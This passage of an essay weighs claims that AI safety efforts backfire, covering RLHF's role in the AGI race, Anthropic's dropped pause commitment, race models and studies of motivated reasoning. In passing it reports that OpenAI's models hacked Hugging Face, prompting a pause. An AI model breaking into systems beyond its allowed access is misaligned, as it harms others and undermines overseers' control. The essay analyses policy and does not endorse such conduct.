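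Christiano's recent decision is easier for outsiders to judge. In September 2026 he joined both the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee, which the OpenAI Foundation describes as a committee of that board. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he estimates the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He says the industry is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". One commenter quoted an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the committee halt a model's release. People can therefore watch whether the committee ever halts one, though another commenter noted that much of the danger comes from training models and using them internally.

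The statement does not discuss the charge about RLHF. Ngo replied that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with low integrity. Christiano confirmed in the comments that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement for departing staff, which included a promise not to disparage the company, but he disputes a critic's account of what else it required. The agreement is a reason not to infer much from his earlier silence about OpenAI, although he did say in 2023 that one could reasonably call the release of ChatGPT a "really destructive decision".

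### Whether the safety gains were larger

Christiano worked on RLHF mainly because he thought researchers had to try simple methods before they could study how those methods fail. He also thinks it is unwise to delay AI by leaving it worse at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters resist them.

Marks argues that today's AI could be worse. Current models could cause a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They also write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and they can help with tasks that have no easily checked answer, such as investigating another model's behaviour. He attributes much of this to companies building AI from language models. He hopes that each generation of AI can help researchers make the next one safe, so even small improvements to current models may be valuable.

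Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but thinks most of this was luck. He also objects that people following Marks's plan would have no reliable sign that they were close to disaster, and could keep believing the plan was working until it failed. Marks leads a team that does this kind of work, so he has an interest in its being valuable. His examples are easy to check but do not show how much safety researchers contributed to them.

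Another objection is that companies would have fixed the obvious problems anyway. Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, argues that a company cannot sell a model that visibly misbehaves, so it will eventually pay for the research needed to fix it. In his view, safety researchers who solve such problems early shorten the time left for problems that are harder to see and less profitable to solve. A commenter replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it without being obvious enough for governments to stop AI development until someone solves it. If so, early work on visible problems still helps, because nobody will pause development to do it later.

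### Restraint and admissions of error

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, answers Ngo by describing what happened when his group did hold back. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thinking. They considered these ideas too likely to speed up AI, so they published nothing and worked on theory instead. Kulveit says people get almost no credit for steps they do not take. His group struggled for several years to keep staff and raise money, though its funding has grown since the start of 2026.

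He adds that people who leave AI companies on principle become famous partly because they joined in the first place. Ngo cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned the public about AI, as an example of integrity. Someone who had refused to join OpenAI would have shown better judgement and attracted much less attention. Ngo concedes that his own time at OpenAI gave him money and prestige that now help him criticise it. He thinks small groups that do reward restraint will achieve more in the long run.

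Kulveit's point also affects the evidence for the charge, because historians can find papers and products that accelerated AI but can't easily find the ideas that researchers kept to themselves. One commenter proposed publishing coded versions of such ideas and revealing them once others had made the same discovery. Another had considered this but decided that proving an idea was good would take too much work.

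Christiano has admitted one important mistake. He developed RLHF early partly so that he could move on to more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other while people judge the result. He expected these methods to start working with fairly small language models, but underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. He accepts that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods better suited to small models. The mistake removes much of the benefit he had claimed for starting early. He also said that the strongest case against the safety community concerned its role in training large language models in the first place, rather than RLHF.

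Irving made a milder admission when he explained why he had left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute. He wrote that safety work inside AI companies also speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing the work anyway were often correct, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

### What could have proved each side wrong

An answer to the charge is more credible if some possible discovery would have refuted it. The answers differ a good deal in this respect:

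| Answer | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT | Chatbots trained well without it fail commercially | Leans against, but Microsoft may have trained Bing badly |
| Others would have done it soon | No independent team does it for years | Leans against for 2020 to 2022 |
| Others would have done it eventually | Almost nothing | None possible |
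| Early progress used up a hardware overhang | Early progress makes chip supply grow much faster | Leans against, unless a later race would have been steeper still |
| Cautious leaders make AI safer | They behave like their rivals when caution is expensive | Disputed |
| Safety gains outweighed the speed-up | Similar gains appear where safety researchers had no influence | Hardly studied |

The claim that the speed-up was small is hard to test. Christiano gave numbers, so people can criticise his assumptions, but nobody can observe when AGI would have arrived without him.

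Habryka, on the other side, also risked being proved wrong. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Bing, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave it with much worse failures than ChatGPT's. Ngo's version of the charge is harder to refute because he does not estimate how much harm the acceleration did and can attribute any good result to luck. A commenter called Lukas objected that most of the people Ngo criticises never thought speeding up AI was always wrong. Lukas said they thought the benefits could outweigh the harm, so Ngo would have to compare the two. Ngo answered that his main complaint was about rationalisation, and that the size of the harm was secondary.

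Even so, Ngo said one fact from the comments moved him slightly towards thinking that the early work on RLHF was a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. Yudkowsky, usually a severe critic of such work, had praised an OpenAI paper that used human feedback to train models to summarise text. He liked that the paper measured how far the method could be pushed before it broke down.

Google's internal records could test both sides' claims more directly. Google had LaMDA, a capable chatbot trained without RLHF, by early 2022. If Google's managers were already planning to release it to the public within months, Christiano's claim that the boom was coming anyway would be much stronger. If they had decided to keep it private indefinitely because of its bad answers, that would support Habryka on both the timing and the importance of RLHF.

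## The claim that pausing alone would make things worse

The defence that cautious people should stay in the lead also applies to future decisions. Some AI companies warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe, but argue that restraint would backfire because a catastrophe would become more likely if they alone stopped developing it. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it gave up a promise to pause.

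### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, since September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but the company says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would then determine how fast AI advances, while the company that paused could no longer study the safety of the most advanced models. The company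 says this situation has not yet arisen.

In a blog post the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold. American politics had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards, since a RAND report had called the highest standard of security for a model "currently not possible". These are reasons to think that Anthropic could not keep its promise, or that keeping it would not persuade anyone else to act, but they do not imply that keeping it would do harm. The same is true of an executive's remark to TIME, quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

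The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their safeguards. Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the backfire claim matters most. If Anthropic then goes ahead mainly because others pose similar risks, it must publish an analysis of those competitors and get approval from its board and a separate trust.

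### What the argument assumes

The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals would carry on at much the same speed.
2. They are less careful than the company that pauses.
3. The company's influence on the rest of the industry depends on staying at or near the front.
4. The safety lost when it falls behind exceeds the safety gained during the pause.

If rivals carried on but were just as careful, a pause would be futile rather than perverse, in Hirschman's terms. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that somebody can build advanced AI safely. Otherwise, a careful company would achieve little by staying ahead. Dario Amodei seems to accept this, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believes safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

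Some rivals are clearly less careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failing grades. But it gave OpenAI, one of Anthropic's closest competitors, the best score of any company for risk assessment. The premise is therefore strong if a pause would put xAI in the lead and much weaker if it would put OpenAI there. However, OpenAI's hacking accident shows that good risk assessment does not prevent every failure.

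Amodei defends staying in front by arguing that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always became more interested in it. He concedes that a company that isn't leading can also do this to some extent, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's history supports the first concession, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, when Anthropic was not the leading company.

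Companies can copy a weaker policy too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again. If Anthropic has as much influence as Amodei believes, its decision to drop a promise to pause probably made it easier for other companies to do without one.

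### When a careful competitor raises the risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how one firm's choices affect the others. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, which is enormously valuable. Safety slows the firm down but lowers the risk of a catastrophe, which would hurt every firm, whoever caused it.

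Their main result is that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

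All the firms in this model have reason to fear catastrophe, so an additional competitor that also fears it still raises the risk if it wants to be first as much as the others do. A government project designed to put safety before speed can lower the risk, partly by encouraging private firms to be more cautious. On this account, a careful company helps only if its caution changes how it divides its resources and the benefit exceeds the harm from making its rivals hurry.

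A simpler, invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that every company in a race is equally likely to win, and that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is then the average of the companies' individual risks:

| Situation | Risk if the careful company wins | Risk if a given rival wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals race without the careful company | – | 20% | 20% |
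| It joins and they do not react | 10% | 20% | 16.7% |
| It joins and they cut corners to keep up | 10% | 26% | 20.7% |
| It then drops out and they keep cutting corners | – | 26% | 26% |
| It then drops out and they return to their old habits | – | 20% | 20% |

If the careful company's joining pushes each rival's risk above 25%, it raises the overall risk. Once the company has joined, dropping out raises the overall risk further unless the rivals become more careful again. So people who think Anthropic's founding was a mistake could oppose a unilateral pause by Anthropic now without contradicting themselves.

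Different assumptions can reverse the effect of adding competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises when there are at least two players, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. Polborn is also one of the three economists who built the model in which more firms make the race riskier, so neither result should count as a forecast.

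### Whether rivals would slow down too

The Chicago model contradicts the premise that rivals would carry on regardless. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. But a company that has already withdrawn one promise to pause will find it harder to convince its competitors of another.

A second model suggests that their response would be modest. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three companies racing through the period in which AI advances from automating programming research to surpassing human scientists in every field:

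| | Racing | One common rule for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 4.1% |

In this model, when only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow part of the way, and risk falls by less than if every company had adopted it. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as illustrative. The model also assumes that every company puts the same fixed effort into safety, so it leaves out the careless rivals on whom the backfire claim depends.

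Companies' behaviour has not settled whether pausing alone would make things worse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably when Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, but praising a proposal does not commit them to following it. OpenAI did pause parts of its development after its models hacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. This shows that a leading company can stop some of its work while others continue, but not that a company will slow down because a competitor has, since OpenAI was reacting to its own accident.

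### How much ground a pause loses

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

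Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this experiment matters much less. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He expects more from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using a new model for AI research. If Anthropic kept this up as AI research became automated, he thinks it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks.

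Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei is describing Anthropic's commercial position and Lifland is describing the arrival of dangerous AI. But the delay shows that Anthropic does not think every unilateral pause backfires. Its claim must be that a long enough pause does, which is hard to assess without knowing how long that is. Anthropic can reverse a six-week pause, but in a two-year pause it might lose its best researchers and its access to chips, and it could not recover those simply by resuming.

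### The government's version

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the argument to countries in September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Taken literally, this means no gain in safety could justify losing the lead, so evidence about how dangerous AI is could not change the conclusion.

The claim is more plausible if limited to long pauses. Amodei estimates that American models usually lead Chinese ones by at most 6 to 12 months. A pause of a few weeks would not give up that lead, but one of several years probably would, even though China has much less computing power.

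Bessent also treats China's decision as fixed. The usual case for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this description, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If both governments came to think that a race could destroy them too, each might prefer to stop if the other did, and distrust would be the main obstacle. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. That plan limits how much China can gain on the United States, because the pause ends if the offer fails, but it requires a way to tell whether China has secretly continued development.

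### Saving a pause for later

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, makes the separate argument that an early pause would use up willingness to pause that the world will need later. This argument does not depend on careless rivals, so it would apply even if every company and country joined the pause.

Suppose that companies and voters will tolerate a total of 12 months of delay, and that a month of safety research is three times as useful when AI is close to being dangerous as it is now. Saving the whole pause until then would be worth 36 months of research today, while pausing for six months now and six later would be worth 24.

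In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees that the usefulness of a pause depends on when it happens. He says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. So someone who accepted Shulman's reasoning in 2023 could support a pause now.

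The argument's weak point is its assumption that there is a fixed amount of willingness to pause. A pause in which nothing visible happens might make people impatient, but companies and governments might also learn from it how to run one. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice. People can also use the argument to postpone a pause at every stage, unless they say beforehand which capability or accident should trigger one.

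### Who gains from the argument

Anthropic would profit from carrying on whether or not a pause would backfire. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Anthropic's own claim that a pause would backfire is therefore weak evidence by itself. Other companies can make the same argument, and Semafor reports that the head of Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns about slowing down alone. Each company may sincerely believe that it is more careful than the others, but at most one of them can be right.

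The Chicago model offers another explanation for racing, in which firms would all prefer a slower race but none can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita points out that such firms may also support common rules out of self-interest, because the rules would ease the pressure to cut corners.

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a protest it had organised. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It also says Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that the Center's announcement cited the company's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

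"Quietly" is unfair if it refers to that decision, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The signatories also include people with opposite views on pausing. Nate Soares and Geoffrey Irving signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Their agreement is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but little evidence about whether a pause would backfire.

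Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. Twelve days later, Amodei published an essay defending the criticized strategy. He admits to many mistakes but says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The training delay he announced in the same essay is a small example, though it came after the criticism and after investors had paid for their shares.

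### What would count against the claim

The clearest evidence against the claim would be rivals slowing down in response to a pause. Anthropic's six-week delay is a poor test of this because it may be too short to affect anyone's plans, and companies do not usually reveal when they start training. Outside evaluators with access to several companies could compare the companies' schedules and safety work before and after one of them announced a longer delay. If the others sped up and cut back their testing, that would support the backfire claim.

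A company could also offer to pause if named competitors did the same. The offer would need a start date, a definition of the work to be stopped, and inspectors acceptable to all the companies. If the competitors refused, that would support the premise that they would carry on. If they accepted, a joint pause would be possible, and the dangers of pausing alone would no longer be a reason to keep going. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is a partial version of such an offer, but it names no competitor or date and leaves Anthropic to judge whether the conditions hold.

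Coordination between companies faces legal obstacles, and Amodei says some useful kinds would need government support. A company that believes only common rules can work should therefore lobby hard for them. Anthropic's record on this is short and uneven. In June 2026 it said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The draft federal bill it circulated that autumn left out Amodei's ideas on pacing. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said they were too new to put into legal language yet, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei's November essay did propose legislation to limit the speed of development. If Anthropic's next draft bill also omits those limits, the excuse that the ideas are new will be much less convincing.

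## How each side dismisses the other's backfire claims

The five disputes have something in common. In each, some people gain if the public believes the backfire claim, and others gain if the public dismisses it:

| Claim | Outcome said to worsen | Counterfactual assumed | Who gains if people believe it | Who gains if people dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of doom feed AI hype | Risk of catastrophe, or attention to present harms | Without the warnings, less money and attention would go to advanced AI | Critics who work on present harms | AI companies known for caution; safety groups that raise money to reduce the risk |
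| Safety rules entrench large companies | Competition, and limits on big companies' power | Without the rules, newcomers would win more of the market | Venture investors; developers who would have to comply | The bills' sponsors; large companies, if the rules do hold back rivals |
| Export controls build up China's chip industry | The American lead in AI | Without the controls, Chinese buyers would have stayed with Nvidia | Nvidia | American AI companies; officials who designed the controls; Chinese chipmakers |
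| The safety community sped up the AGI race | Time left to make AGI safe | Without its work, others would have built chatbots much later | Campaigners for a pause; opponents of AI regulation | Founders, funders and safety staff of the leading companies |
| Pausing alone makes things worse | Risk of catastrophe | Without the pause, the careful company would keep its influence over the industry | The company and its shareholders | Its competitors; campaigners for a pause |

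It would suit Anthropic if people dismissed the first four claims and believed the fifth. All five of those judgements could still be correct.

### Ways of avoiding a test

Testing a backfire claim is slow because someone must first specify all five of its parts. Opponents of regulation and members of the safety community both take shortcuts, often in good faith.

One shortcut is to question the speaker's funding or employer. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt attacks the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. She notes that Elon Musk's foundation supplied €3.5 million of the institute's €4 million budget for 2021 and attributes its mission to his money and his fears. On the safety side, a participant in the forum discussion of *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment* made a milder challenge, asking another whether they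 worked for a major AGI company and suggesting they disclose it if so, but adding that they seemed to be acting in good faith. Asking about conflicts of interest is reasonable, but the answer cannot show whether a pause or a regulation would backfire.

People also change the outcome they are arguing about. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that government involvement will probably make the most dangerous parts of AI worse, because governments are short-sighted, compete militarily and favour well-organised groups. But when he discusses senators who want royalties for musicians, he admits that such rules are less risky than "misaligned killbots" and objects instead that they limit AI's benefits. Limiting benefits is a drawback of regulation, but it does not make AI more dangerous. On the safety side, Richard Ngo similarly changed the outcome when he said that his main complaint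 about the AGI race was rationalisation and that the size of the harm was secondary.

Another shortcut is to demand more proof of unwelcome claims than of welcome ones. Weiss-Blatt complains that the pause letter gave no evidence that advanced language models threaten humanity's existence. Yet she quotes a Meta employee's assurance that leading AI companies take safety "very seriously" without asking for evidence. On the safety side, the LessWrong post that dismissed the distraction claim because of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments held welcome evidence to a low standard. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* describes both parts of this double standard, confirmation bias (uncritical acceptance of evidence that fits one's politics) and disconfirmation bias (excessive scrutiny of evidence that does not).

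The choice of past regulations as examples can also determine the conclusion. Tabarrok's main example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes US agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. He says it now obstructs the switch to clean energy because it exempts oil and gas but not solar or wind farms. He also cites nuclear technology, saying governments built weapons while cracking down on civilian use. A commenter, tlevin, replied with laws he considers successful, including the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. He argued that Tabarrok would have to show that failures like NEPA outnumber such successes or are much more relevant to AI.

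Tlevin is right about what the argument requires, but his own list is just as selective. Tabarrok points out that many AI safety proposals would require permits for models, which is one reason to think NEPA is especially relevant. That makes NEPA a fair warning about licensing but a weaker one about disclosure laws such as SB 53. However, Tabarrok also calls the environmental movement of the 1970s a reasonable upper bound on what AI safety lobbying could achieve. The same movement produced the Clean Air Act of 1970, so that law belongs in his sample too. It would be fairer to choose a rule for selecting laws, such as including every major federal environmental law of that decade, before looking at how they turned out.

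Finally, people appeal to counterfactuals that nobody can check. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* offers a series of very short stories about how regulation might backfire. It does not predict that all of them will happen, and some are deliberately mutually exclusive. The stories are useful to someone drafting a law, but no single outcome could prove them wrong. On the safety side, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, answered Tabarrok that regulation often misfires but that "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". Ngo objected to this form of argument because people who wrongly believe that everything is doomed may take reckless risks. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Surgeons can make that judgment from records of many similar patients, treated and untreated, but there are no such records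 of other worlds with AGI.

A milder version compares a real bill with an ideal one. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) is puzzled that writers he admires agree that targeted rules on catastrophic risk are necessary but oppose the actual bills. They may be right about each bill, but a bill should usually be compared with having no new law.

### Experiments on motivated reasoning

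Psychologists have studied why sincere people apply such double standards. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed earlier research and concluded that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. This is easy in backfire disputes, because several counterfactuals usually seem reasonable.

The classic experiment is by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who published it in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not, along with criticisms of each. The students rated both on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people who had taken part in an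 online study in 2014:

| How convincing people found each study | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Finds no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Both groups were more impressed by the study that agreed with them, and the replication found gaps of similar size, so this bias in judging evidence seems to be real.

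The experiment is more famous for its second result, that mixed evidence drove the two sides further apart. Supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. But these figures were the students' own reports of how their views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found this polarisation. The experiment also had no control group, since every student read both studies. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different mixtures of evidence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they saw.

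*Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* found that polarisation does occur, but infrequently, and *Confronting Core Issues* notes that experiments may have missed it by using topics people do not care about deeply enough. But the better evidence suggests that a supporter of export controls could judge an unwelcome study unfairly and still be slightly persuaded by it.

### Whether skill with numbers makes bias worse

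In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) asked whether people who are good with numbers are less prone to this bias. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study, which tested a skin cream in some versions and a ban on carrying concealed handguns in others. They also swapped the column labels so that the same numbers showed either improvement or deterioration.

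The problem was designed to mislead a hasty reader. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of the 300 people who used a cream got better, and so did 80 of the 100 who did not use it. The cream looks effective because the 200 users who got better outnumber both the 100 users who got worse and the 80 non-users who got better. But only 67% of users got better, compared with 80% of non-users. In the study by Kahan and colleagues, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer.

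People with higher numeracy did better on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. On the gun ban problem, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. Among people with high numeracy, those whose side the data favoured were 45 percentage points more likely to read the data correctly than those whose side it contradicted, compared with a gap of 25 points among people with low numeracy. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people make the effort to find the right answer only when the obvious one is unwelcome.

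That conclusion has not held up well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts one successful independent replication, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and Peters had suggested that the failures might be due to small and unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people from a representative American panel on five topics, including gun control. Numeracy helped people about equally whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. People were still 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, and most of this effect remained after the researchers accounted for people's prior beliefs about the topic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, however, found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans on similar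 problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

### What this implies about experts

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. The best-known recent evidence about researchers is in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026). It uses an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers, in 71 teams, analysed the same data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the analysis, the researchers said whether they wanted tougher or looser immigration laws. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support than teams that opposed it. The gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates, and five research design choices accounted for about two-thirds of it.

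This result may not hold. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, report that a coding error excluded 80 estimates by four teams whose results contradicted the pattern, and that the effect was no longer statistically significant once they corrected it. Borjas and Breznau contest the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, though they acknowledge that their sample was small. Until someone repeats the experiment with more teams opposed to immigration, the result is weak evidence that experts' politics shape their findings.

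Professional training may protect people from bias within their own field. *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, a study of 253 sitting judges, found that judges were as divided as the public on questions such as climate change, but concluded that professional judgement can counteract this bias in legal problems. Lawyers in the study with different cultural outlooks also largely agreed on the legal problems, while law students split along the same lines as the public, though less sharply.

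Experts in AI policy debates often speak about questions outside their field. A machine-learning researcher may know a lot about language models and very little about how Chinese officials respond to trade restrictions. The experiments support asking such people for their reasoning and data instead of relying on their credentials. None of the experiments tested AI experts, so the results do not show that AI experts are more biased than other people. An average bias across a group also cannot show that a particular expert is wrong about a given claim.

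### The reversal test

Dan Kahan joked in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that motivated reasoning might make us notice it only in people who disagree with us. One safeguard against this is to ask whether a speaker would accept the same argument, with evidence of the same quality, if it favoured the other side. If not, the speaker should be able to name a relevant difference between the two cases.

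Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried a version of this on people reading studies of the death penalty. They told some participants to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This reduced bias more than telling people to be fair. Researchers can also run the test without readers knowing. Borjas and Breznau describe an experiment in which psychologists each reviewed one of two manuscripts about student activists that differed only in their conclusion. Left-leaning reviewers gave a higher ranking to the version in which the activists had greater well-being than other students.

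Tabarrok says that supporters of regulation must do more than show that private companies have bad incentives. They must also give a reason to believe that governments can reliably improve those incentives. By the same reasoning, opponents of regulation who show that governments have bad incentives must also show that companies can reliably control the danger. A LessWrong commenter raised roughly this objection, asking him why anyone should entrust existential risk to firms that care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that firms are better than governments at taking account of future costs. A retiring farmer, for example, will not exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm.

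The farmer has a reason to protect what he can sell, but that reason does not extend to preventing harm to other people or a catastrophe that leaves no buyers. Tabarrok conceded that firms' incentives are "very misaligned in important ways", but he requires proof of reliability only from governments. He therefore fails the test on this point, though governments might still be worse than companies.

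An AI company could reverse Kokotajlo's argument too. It could admit that building AGI might go badly, but say it has to try because worlds where only careless companies build it are even more doomed. Kokotajlo would probably reject that unless the company had much better evidence. He could reply that the cases differ because he wants, at minimum, only for companies to report publicly what their systems can do, and a government can repeal a reporting rule. But then his case depends on the rule being a small, reversible burden, and the claim about doomed worlds adds little. He handles evidence against his own side better. He told Ngo that he had called regulatory capture the most likely scenario, and that it had made him seriously question whether his work was helping.

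People can fail the reversal test for good reasons. If someone already has strong evidence for a claim, a study that contradicts it is more likely to contain a mistake, and they are right to check it more carefully. But they should be able to say what that evidence is. Someone who passes the test has shown only that they are consistent, and may still be wrong.

### Disagreements about facts, causes and values

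Two people who both passed the test could still disagree about a backfire claim, because they might be disagreeing about different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the sources of disagreement in AI debates. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They then paired optimists with pessimists on three topics and classified the points on which their reasoning conflicted.

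The table shows each type of premise's share of the root disagreements, meaning those that do not merely follow from another disagreement. The figures in brackets are the shares expected if people disagreed about each type in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of disagreement | Human extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
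| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Current facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Values | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | About 33% (26%) |

Most of the remaining disagreements were about definitions. The guests used facts constantly but seldom disagreed about them. Values mattered most in the debate about relationships, which was partly about whether a friendship with a machine can count as real. That debate was small, however, and its excess of disagreements about values was not statistically significant.

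A single dispute can combine several types of disagreement. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about the causal questions of whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the labour market will recover without help. They also disagree about whether the transition is desirable on balance and whether it justifies urgent government action, which are questions of value. Better economic data could help answer the causal questions but would not settle the questions of value.

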